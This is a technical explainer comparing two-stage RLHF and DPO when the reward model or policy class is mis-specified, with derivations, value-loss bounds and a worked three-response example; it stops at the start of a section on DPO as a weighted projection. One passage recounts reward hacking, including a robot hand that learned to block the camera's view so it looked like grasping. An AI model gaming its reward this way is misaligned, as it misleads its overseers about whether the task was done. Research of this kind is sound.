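# Reward-model and policy mis-specification in RLHF, and their effect on the final policy

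## Two ways to train a policy from preferences, and what mis-specification means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A developer starts with a model that already follows instructions reasonably well, shows people pairs of its responses, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. Researchers call the language model a *policy*, a rule $\pi(y\mid x)$ that gives a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

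Developers can train a policy from human preferences in two ways. In two-stage RLHF, they first train a reward model to score responses as people would, then train the policy to earn high scores. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they fit the policy directly to the preferences, without a separate reward model. In theory, both methods reach the same policy if the networks are flexible enough to represent the right answer. A network is *mis-specified* if no setting of its parameters can represent that answer. Either the reward model or the policy can be mis-specified, and it matters which one is, because only two-stage RLHF relies on a separate reward model.

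### From preferences to rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The human judge preferred the second answer. The record of this judgement holds the prompt, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"), but no measure of how much better the winner was.

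Both methods get from choices to scores through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes a *true reward* $r^*(x,y)$, a hidden number for each response, such that the probability of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. In general the gap is the logarithm of the odds. (The model can fail outright: the pooled choices of people who disagree may fit no single scalar reward.)

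A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Developers choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is just logistic regression on the differences in features between winner and loser.

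### The regularised value and the policy that maximises it

The second stage needs a definition of a good policy. Expected reward alone will not do, because a learned reward is reliable only on responses that resemble its training data, and a policy free to move anywhere can drift towards responses with undeserved high scores. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for departing from a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this training began:

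$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalised. Nobody can observe the true reward $r^*$, so the developer has to train with the learned reward instead. The regularised value $V$, which uses $r^*$, is the standard for judging the resulting policy.

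Among all conceivable policies, the best one has a closed form. Fix a prompt and write the KL term out, so that everything sits inside one average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r^*(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a policy, except that it does not sum to 1 over the responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and gives

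$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The value at this prompt equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with true rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. The optimal policy then gives the better response a probability of 73% with $\beta=1$, 88% with $\beta=0.5$, and 99.995% with $\beta=0.1$.

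### How DPO inverts the formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the closed form backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Anyone who had the optimal policy could therefore read the true reward off it, were it not for $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response that is far too large to compute for a language model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response, it is the same in both rewards, and the subtraction removes it. Write $\rho^*(x,y)=\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies a response's reference probability. Then

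$$p^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho^*(x,y_1)}{\rho^*(x,y_2)}\Big).$$

This links the preferences to the optimal policy with no reward function in between. The remaining step is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stands, and to choose its parameters $\theta$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. With $\rho_\theta$ for the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to the reference policy, the loss to minimise is

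$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the *implicit reward*. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, whereas online DPO draws new ones during training from the current policy or a variant of it.

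In the two-response example with $\beta=1$, the true rewards are 1 and 0, and the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are $\log(0.73/0.5)\approx 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5)\approx -0.62$. Both implicit rewards are lower than the true ones by $\log Z\approx 0.62$, so the gap between them is still 1. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$, count as the same reward. They predict the same preferences, because $f(x)$ cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses. They also have the same optimal policy, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator of the closed form and $Z(x)$. Preference data therefore can't distinguish these rewards, and training a policy doesn't require distinguishing them.

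Rafailov and colleagues prove that each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of some policy, provided the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. Rewards in a family differ by a constant, which may vary between prompts but must be the same for all responses to one prompt. A bonus for long responses differs between responses to the same prompt, so it changes both the preferences and the optimal policy. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built OpenAI's InstructGPT by two-stage RLHF. For convenience, they used the freedom to add a constant to shift their reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

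### Model classes and the two mis-specifications

A network with a fixed architecture cannot represent every function. The reward functions that a reward model can represent, across all settings of its parameters, form the *reward class* $\mathcal{F}$, and the policies that a language model can represent form the *policy class* $\Pi$. Every policy has an implicit reward, and the implicit rewards of the policies in $\Pi$ form the *implicit reward class* $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. A function is *realisable* when it is in the relevant class, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces it exactly (for rewards, up to a constant for each prompt).

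*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses linear rewards, $r_\omega(x,y)=\omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features of the prompt and response. If people dislike long answers and nothing in $\phi$ carries information about length, no choice of weights $\omega$ gives the true reward. The policies are log-linear, with $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}$ for another list of features $\psi$. By the closed form, the optimal policy is in this class only if $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+r^*/\beta$ is linear in $\psi$, up to a constant for each prompt. So even when both models use the same features, the true reward can be realisable and the optimal policy not, because $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ may not be linear in those features, even up to such a constant.

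The two definitions, which follow Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, are these:

- **Reward mis-specification:** the true reward is not in the reward class, $r^*\notin\mathcal{F}$.
- **Policy mis-specification:** the optimal policy is not in the policy class, $\pi^*\notin\Pi$.

Reward-model mis-specification and policy mis-specification can occur separately or together. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ here is the best among all policies, including those outside the policy class. The class always has a best achievable value, and under policy mis-specification that value is lower than $V(\pi^*)$.

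For DPO, it is more useful to describe policy mis-specification in terms of implicit rewards. $\pi^*$ is the only policy whose implicit reward equals $r^*$ up to a constant for each prompt, so $\pi^*$ lies in $\Pi$ exactly when $r^*$ lies in $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses "reward misspecification in DPO" to mean that no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward, which is policy mis-specification under the definitions above. Policy mis-specification also depends on $\beta$ and the reference policy, since both enter $\pi^*$, whereas the developer's choices for the second stage don't affect whether the reward class contains $r^*$.

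### Other problems that go by the same name

In much of the safety literature, "reward misspecification" means a badly chosen goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the term whenever the training reward fails to preserve the ordering given by what the developers actually want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses it similarly, comparing proxy rewards with true ones, and reports that policies can exploit a proxy even when the two are positively correlated. This problem is different from having too small a network, as an example in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) shows. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because that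 looked like grasping in the images. Even if a reward model had reproduced those judgements perfectly, the hand would still have failed to grasp the object. In the definitions above, $r^*$ is whatever function generates the recorded preferences, even if they are mistaken, and a larger network only fits that function more closely.

Mis-specification can also mean a wrong assumption about how people give feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a learner that assumes feedback is tailored to its needs when the person was only responding to the task, which is a worse mistake than the reverse.

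Noisy labels are a separate problem from mis-specification. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. This is consistent with a reward function that fits the data, because the Bradley-Terry model treats choices as random. Two people choosing independently would agree at that rate if every pair had a reward gap of about 1.6. Noise of this kind averages out as the number of samples grows. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting error in the estimated preference probabilities at the order of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ samples. Mis-specification remains even with clean, unlimited preference data, which is the setting in which Gopalan and colleagues derive their failures of DPO. Noise is harder to separate from mis-specification when labellers share a mistake. Casper and colleagues note that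 errors can be correlated across annotators, who may, for example, all come to favour evasive answers. Such an error is better treated as a badly chosen goal, because collecting more labels reinforces it.

A training run that stopped early also leaves a gap between the network and the truth. Yang and colleagues use one term for the distance between the target and the best policy in the class, and another for the distance between that best policy and the one that training returned. Longer or better optimisation shrinks only the second distance. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately stopped early, training their reward model for a single pass over the data because further passes quickly overfitted it. A poor score from such a model is weak evidence of what its class could represent. Shi and colleagues extend the term to a shortage of data, which they call "implicit" mis-specification, but they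 analyse it separately from the case of unlimited data.

### Why the DPO derivation assumed realisability, and how it can fail

Rafailov and colleagues derived the closed form for "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning all probability distributions over responses. The derivation needs this assumption because its last step sets the divergence from $\pi^*$ to zero, which is possible only if the class contains $\pi^*$. If the class lacks $\pi^*$, the maximiser is some other policy, and the logarithm of its ratio to the reference policy no longer gives the reward. Gopalan and colleagues call the assumed class *tabular*, with an adjustable probability for every pair of prompt and response. For such a class, Rafailov and colleagues are right that DPO's change of variables loses no generality. Shi and colleagues list many other theoretical studies that make the same assumption, and they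 confirm that the two methods reach the same value, $V(\pi^*)$, when the reward and policy classes are both realisable and data is unlimited.

Real language models are far from tabular. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, and its responses could run to about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has something like $10^{4700}$ possible responses of that length. Gopalan and colleagues treat a reward function over $m$ prompt-response pairs as a point in $m$-dimensional space. The implicit rewards of a network with $d$ parameters form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions in that space. Because $d$ is far smaller than $m$, the true reward will typically not lie on the surface.

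The counting argument makes it almost certain that exact realisability fails. But the true reward may still lie very close to the surface, because human preferences are not a random point in that space and language models are good at the kind of structure preferences have. Yang and colleagues expect a small gap for networks with more parameters than they need to fit their data, but their gap is a maximum over the comparisons in the dataset. A policy could match all of those comparisons and still be far from $\pi^*$ on responses that nobody compared, so the two papers do not really contradict each other.

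The usual evidence that reward models are mis-specified is their size. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. Shi and colleagues cite this as a clear disparity in what the two networks could represent. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller model because a 175-billion-parameter reward model needed far more computation and trained less stably. Larger reward models could reach a lower validation loss, which hints that the small one was missing something, but in preliminary experiments the 6-billion-parameter model led to equally strong policies. By 2025, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), it was common practice to use reward models at least as complex as the policy, often built from the same architecture and starting checkpoint. This removes the size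 argument for reward mis-specification, though a large reward class can still leave out the true reward.

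## How each error lowers the value of the final policy

When a model class does not contain the right answer, training has to return a different one, and the drop in the regularised value $V$ measures how much worse it is. This drop has an exact formula for a policy error, while for a reward error it depends on how large the error is compared with $\beta$.

### The loss from a small policy class

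At a single prompt, a policy's value equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the optimal policy's value is just $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting and averaging over prompts gives

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

This holds exactly, for every policy and every training method. Shi and colleagues rely on it in their proofs. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves it for sequences of decisions, where the divergences at successive steps add up. A language model chooses one token at a time, so its loss accumulates over tokens in the same way, averaged over the trained model's own responses.

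The order of the two policies in the divergence matters because, when $\beta$ is small, a policy loses less by leaving out a good response than by producing bad ones. Suppose two responses are equally good and $\pi^*$ gives each a probability of 50%. A policy that always gives the first one loses $\beta\log 2$, which is 0.069 at $\beta=0.1$ and shrinks with $\beta$. If a policy instead gives 10% of its probability to a response whose reward is 1 lower than the best, its loss approaches the expected reward it gives up, 0.1, as $\beta$ shrinks.

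No method can return a policy from outside the class. Write $\pi_\Pi$ for the best policy in the class. The loss of any other policy in the class then splits in two:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_\Pi)}_{\text{forced by the policy class}}+\underbrace{V(\pi_\Pi)-V(\pi)}_{\text{added by the method}}.$$

The forced loss is $\beta$ times the smallest average divergence from $\pi^*$ that any policy in the class achieves. It would remain even if the developer knew the true reward exactly. Two-stage RLHF and DPO can differ only in the loss that each method adds to it.

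### The loss from a reward error

Suppose the learned reward $\hat r$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward for every prompt and response, once we have added whatever constant for each prompt brings the two closest together. Let $V_{\hat r}$ be the regularised value with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. The KL penalty is the same in $V$ and $V_{\hat r}$, so the two values of any one policy differ by at most $\epsilon$. Two-stage RLHF returns the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $V_{\hat r}$ within the class. Therefore

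$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-\epsilon\;\ge\;V_{\hat r}(\pi_\Pi)-\epsilon\;\ge\;V(\pi_\Pi)-2\epsilon.$$

In the worst case, the learned reward overrates the chosen policy by $\epsilon$ and underrates the best one by $\epsilon$, for a total error of $2\epsilon$. Nika and colleagues add the same $2\epsilon$ to their bound for two-stage RLHF when the true reward is not linear in the features, and more data does not reduce it.

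In the chain of inequalities above, $\epsilon$ must be the error of the reward that training returned. Nika and colleagues instead define it as the distance from the true reward to a good approximation in the reward class, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the smallest worst-case error in the class. Maximum likelihood fits the pairs in the dataset on average, so it will leave a large error on a rare response if that improves the fit on common ones. Training may therefore never find a good approximation even when the reward class contains one.

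The bound can be tight. For example, suppose the policy class has only two members, one that always answers A and one that always answers B, and the reference policy gives each answer 50% probability. Both policies then incur the same KL penalty. If A is better by slightly less than $2\epsilon$, and the learned reward underrates A by $\epsilon$ and overrates B by $\epsilon$, the second stage picks B and loses almost the full $2\epsilon$. I expect the bound to be very loose for language models, because a single badly scored response among the huge number of possible ones makes $\epsilon$ large, even if no policy of interest ever writes it.

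### Why small reward errors cost much less

The picture changes when the policy class is unrestricted. Write $\delta(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)$ for the reward error. The second stage then returns $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, which is the same as $\hat\pi\propto\pi^*e^{\delta/\beta}$. Putting this into the identity for the value loss gives, at each prompt,

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta]-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big].$$

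If $\delta$ is small compared with $\beta$, the first term is about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\delta]+\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/\beta$ and the second is about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\delta]+\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/(2\beta)$. The averages cancel, which leaves

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}{2\beta}.$$

An error that is the same for all responses to a prompt has no variance and does not lower the policy's value. For other errors, because $\pi^*$ maximizes $V$, a small change from $\pi^*$ has no first-order effect on $V$, and the loss is quadratic in the error. The error changes the log-probabilities by an amount of order $\delta/\beta$, so the loss is of order $\beta(\delta/\beta)^2$.

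Liu turns the approximation into a bound. If the errors at a prompt differ by at most $\beta$, the loss is at most $0.72\,\mathrm{Var}(\delta)/\beta$, where the variance is over the trained policy's responses. The constant falls towards 1/2 as the errors shrink. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, the loss is at most about 0.0005, compared with 0.02 under the $2\epsilon$ bound.

In the earlier example, two responses have true rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta=1$. A reward model that overstates the gap between the rewards by 0.2 lowers the final policy's value by 0.0037. Overstating the gap by 0.4 lowers it by 0.0137, nearly four times as much.

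The loss is no longer quadratic when the reward error is large compared with $\beta$. Suppose the learned reward rates two responses equally when one is really better by $g$. The policy stays at 50% each, and the identity gives a loss of exactly $\beta\log\cosh(g/2\beta)$. This is about $g^2/(8\beta)$ when $g$ is much smaller than $\beta$, and approaches $g/2$ when $g$ is much larger. Liu uses this function to prove that a learner with limited samples cannot avoid either regime. Liu also simulated a small decision problem in which estimation errors shrink like $1/\sqrt N$ in the number of samples $N$. The worst-case loss fell like $1/\sqrt N$ at first, then like $1/N$ once the errors were small compared with $\beta$. Liu's learner knew the rewards and estimated the dynamics, but errors lead to loss in the same way as in RLHF.

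Other work on KL-regularised learning uses similar inequalities. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the loss by the mean squared reward error divided by $\beta$. This bound holds for errors of any size, provided the learned reward never underestimates the true one. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) shows that the number of samples needed to reach a small enough target loss scales with the inverse of the target rather than its inverse square. Hong and colleagues extend the quadratic approach to reward classes that do not contain the true reward.

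The variance depends on the responses the trained policy generates, but the reward model is trained on the responses people compared. Shi and colleagues show that if the policy class can fit every reward the model might learn, the reward model should minimise the squared error in reward differences over pairs sampled from the resulting policy. Ordinary reward-model training minimises a different loss on different pairs, so when the reward class is mis-specified, it can select a reward that leads to a worse policy than another reward in the class would.

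With a restricted policy class, the loss in value may no longer be quadratic in the reward error, as the class with only two policies shows. If the class is smooth and has a single best policy in its interior, the value is again flat at its maximum, and sufficiently small reward errors again cause only a quadratic loss.

### Each method's policy is optimal for the reward it learned

So far, reward errors have concerned two-stage RLHF. Shi and colleagues bring DPO into the same account by writing the two methods in one form:

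$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_{\hat r_{\text{RLHF}}}(\pi),\qquad \pi_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_{\hat r_{\text{DPO}}}(\pi).$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the reward model's output and $\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of DPO's policy. For two-stage RLHF, the equation describes the second stage. For DPO, it follows from the closed form, because substituting the implicit reward into $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ gives $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$. DPO's policy is therefore the best of all policies for its own implicit reward, including those in the policy class.

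Any gap in performance between the methods therefore comes from a difference in the rewards they learned. If both learned the same reward, up to a constant for each prompt, they would return equally good policies (and the same policy, if the maximiser is unique). The $2\epsilon$ bound also holds for DPO, where $\epsilon$ is the error of the implicit reward.

However, the two learned rewards come from different classes. The reward model can learn anything in $\mathcal{F}$, while DPO can learn only rewards in the implicit reward class $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$. If the policy class is too small, $\mathcal{F}_\Pi$ does not contain the true reward, and DPO has a reward error even with unlimited clean data. DPO may then lose value both because the policy class excludes $\pi^*$ and because the wrong implicit reward can lead it to a policy that isn't the best in the class. Two-stage RLHF with a good reward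 model has only the first of these losses. If $\mathcal{F}$ is too small instead, only two-stage RLHF loses value.

A reward can fit the preferences better and still lead to a worse policy, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Their summary of the principle, "Better reward learning yields higher expected value," is right if "better" refers to the resulting policy rather than to the fit.

### Three responses in four cases

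The example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. People compare all three pairs equally often, and the data is unlimited. Each response has a list of features, and C's list is the average of A's and B's. Shi and colleagues reuse this construction in several proofs, with different restrictions on the two classes. The values below use $\beta=0.1$.

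With both classes unrestricted, the two methods find the optimal policy, which gives A and B almost exactly 50% each and C about 0.002%. Its value is

$$\beta\log Z=0.1\,\log\frac{2e^{10}+1}{3}\approx 0.959.$$

The expected reward is almost 1, and the KL penalty for abandoning C takes off about 0.041.

Now suppose the reward must be linear in the features. C's features are the average of A's and B's, so C's reward must be the average of theirs. If A and B both get 1, C must also get 1, so a linear reward can't represent the true reward. The data can influence only the difference $u=r(A)-r(B)$.

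The true preference probabilities are 50% for A against B, and $\sigma(1)\approx 73\%$ for either A or B against C. Raising $u$ makes A's wins over C more probable and B's wins over C less probable. When we add up the losses for the three pairs, the 73% cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}(u)=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(u)+\log\sigma(-u)\big]-\big[\log\sigma(u/2)+\log\sigma(-u/2)\big].$$

This function is symmetric, since replacing $u$ with $-u$ only swaps the terms inside each bracket. It is also convex, so its minimum is at $u=0$. The best linear fit therefore gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each response wins any comparison with probability 1/2. The same would happen with true rewards of 100, 100 and 0.

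Here, a linear policy class consists of policies proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the list of features. Their implicit rewards are linear in the same features, up to a constant, so DPO with these policies solves the same fitting problem as the linear reward model and finds the same constant reward. The policy with a constant implicit reward is the reference policy, so DPO returns that policy, with an expected reward of 2/3 and no KL penalty.

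**Only the policy class is linear.** Two-stage RLHF learns the rewards 1, 1 and 0 exactly, then searches for the best linear policy. The log-probability of C must lie halfway between those of A and B, so no linear policy can favour both A and B over C. The best linear policy puts almost all its probability on one of them, say A. This keeps nearly all the reward but incurs a larger KL penalty, giving a value of about $1-0.1\log 3\approx 0.890$. DPO stays at the reference policy, with a value of 0.667.

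When **only the reward class is linear**, two-stage RLHF learns a constant reward. Its second stage could represent any policy, but a constant reward leaves only the KL penalty to optimise, so it returns the reference policy, which has a value of 0.667. DPO has an unrestricted policy class, so it fits the preferences exactly and reaches a value of 0.959.

When both classes are linear, the reward model and DPO learn the same constant reward, so both methods return the reference policy, which has a value of 0.667.

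The losses below are relative to 0.959, and some of the last digits differ through rounding.

| Linear class | Method | Final value | Forced by the policy class | Added by the method |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | Either | 0.959 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy only | Two-stage RLHF | 0.890 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Policy only | DPO | 0.667 | 0.069 | 0.223 |
| Reward only | Two-stage RLHF | 0.667 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Reward only | DPO | 0.959 | 0 | 0 |
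| Both | Either | 0.667 | 0.069 | 0.223 |

When only the reward class is linear, the policy class causes no loss, so the whole loss of 0.293 is attributed to two-stage RLHF. Any linear reward leads to a linear policy, so no linear reward could have achieved a value above 0.890. This limit accounts for 0.069 of the loss, and the way the reward model fits the data accounts for the other 0.223.

A linear reward that does achieve 0.890 gives A a reward of 1, B a reward of −1 and C a reward of 0. It describes people's preferences poorly, predicting that they will choose C over B 73% of the time when they actually do so 27% of the time. The constant reward fits the preferences better but leads to a worse policy, so a learned reward's accuracy on comparisons doesn't determine how good the resulting policy is.

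The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If the dataset contained only the comparisons between A and C, a third of the current total, the linear fit would put A above C by exactly 1, and DPO with linear policies would recover to 0.890. The fit collapses to a constant because A and B balance exactly, so the example proves that losses of this size are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

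### How beta changes which error dominates

The learned reward model does not depend on $\beta$, but the value lost to its errors does. In the example where only the reward class is linear, two-stage RLHF always returns the reference policy. Its loss is 0.011 at $\beta=10$, 0.097 at $\beta=1$ and 0.293 at $\beta=0.1$, and it approaches 1/3 as $\beta$ goes to zero. The quadratic formula is accurate at $\beta=10$, where it also gives 0.011. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the reward errors differ by ten times $\beta$, and the formula gives 1.1, which is more than the total reward available.

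A smaller $\beta$ can make a reward error less harmful. With two responses whose true rewards are 1 and 0, overstating the gap by 0.2 lowers the final policy's value by 0.0037 at $\beta=1$ but only about 0.000003 at $\beta=0.1$. At the smaller $\beta$, the optimal policy already chooses the better response almost every time, and the error doesn't change which response is better. In Liu's simulations, the loss also fell exponentially as one action's advantage grew. At small $\beta$, large losses come from errors that change which response is ranked first.

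The forced loss also depends on $\beta$, both directly and because $\pi^*$ changes with it. If the policy class contains the reference policy, the forced loss can't exceed the reference policy's loss, which is at most $1/(8\beta)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. (Liu proves a version of this bound for sequences of decisions.) So when $\beta$ is large, even a very limited class of this kind loses little, mostly because the optimal policy stays close to the reference. If the class can't represent the reference policy, the forced loss grows in proportion to $\beta$ once $\beta$ is large enough.

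With only the policy class linear, the example gives these values:

| $\beta$ | Optimal policy | Best linear policy (two-stage RLHF) | DPO | Forced loss | Added by DPO |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.763 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.097 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.667 | 0.069 | 0.223 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.667 | 0.007 | 0.322 |

At $\beta=1$ DPO adds no loss, even though it has learned nothing. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to C's. For $h>0$, the slope of the value has the same sign as $\sinh h-\beta h(2+\cosh h)$, which is negative whenever $\beta\ge 1/3$. Moving away from the reference policy then increases the KL penalty more than the reward, so the reference policy is the best linear policy. When $\beta$ is below 1/3, the two methods give different policies. As $\beta$ shrinks further, always answering A becomes nearly optimal, so the restriction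 to linear policies causes little loss, and DPO's implicit reward accounts for nearly all of DPO's loss.

In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises DPO's total loss from 0.293 to 0.329. Nika and colleagues reach a more optimistic result, but they assume that the policy class contains an optimal policy, which is not true in the example. They bound one part of DPO's loss by a multiple of $\beta$ times the divergence between the best log-linear policy and $\pi^*$, and conclude that DPO can remove this part by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows. The best linear policy's loss does fall, from 0.069 to 0.007, but DPO doesn't return that policy.

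## When the policy class is too small

Shi and colleagues prove that when the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class excludes the optimal policy, two-stage RLHF reaches the highest value any policy in the class can achieve. DPO can fall short of that value, even with unlimited clean data.

In their setting, people compare pairs of responses sampled from the reference policy. With unlimited data, these comparisons determine the reward difference between any two responses that the reference policy can produce. Since the reward class contains the true reward, the reward model learns it exactly, up to a constant for each prompt. The second stage then maximises $V$ itself over the policy class, and the maximum is the best-in-class value by definition. DPO also returns a member of the policy class, so it can't do better:

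$$V(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})=V(\pi_\Pi)\ \ge\ V(\pi_{\text{DPO}}).$$

Shi and colleagues prove that the inequality can be strict using the example of the three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0, where DPO stays at the reference policy. The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, and in that example there is no gap when $\beta$ is at least 1/3.

### When either stage of RLHF is inexact

The theorem assumes that the first stage learns the true reward and that the second stage finds the best policy for it. Suppose instead that the learned reward is within $\epsilon$ of the true one everywhere, and that the second stage returns a policy whose value under the learned reward is $\eta$ below the maximum. The earlier chain of inequalities then gives

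$$V(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ V(\pi_\Pi)-2\epsilon-\eta.$$

Two-stage RLHF is therefore still guaranteed to outperform DPO when the loss added by DPO exceeds $2\epsilon+\eta$. In the same example at $\beta=0.1$, DPO adds 0.223, so if the second stage were exact, two-stage RLHF would still do better with reward errors of up to 0.11. When DPO adds only a small loss, a slight reward error can make two-stage RLHF the worse method.

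The second stage can fail even with a perfect reward model. With rewards 1, 1 and 0, moving probability towards A is exactly as good as moving it towards B, so the gradient of $V$ is zero at the reference policy, where training starts. Gradient ascent with exact gradients would stay there, as DPO does. When $\beta$ is below 1/3, the reference policy is a minimum of $V$ within the class, so the noise in sampled gradients would soon push the policy away.

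Training language models is difficult for more ordinary reasons. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the developer has to keep generating new responses during the second stage, hold the divergence from the reference policy steady, and tune several sensitive settings. I would therefore not assume that $\eta$ is small.

### DPO as a weighted projection

The theorem shows that DPO can underperform, but not which policy DPO produces when it does. Gopalan and colleagues identify that policy by rewriting the DPO loss.

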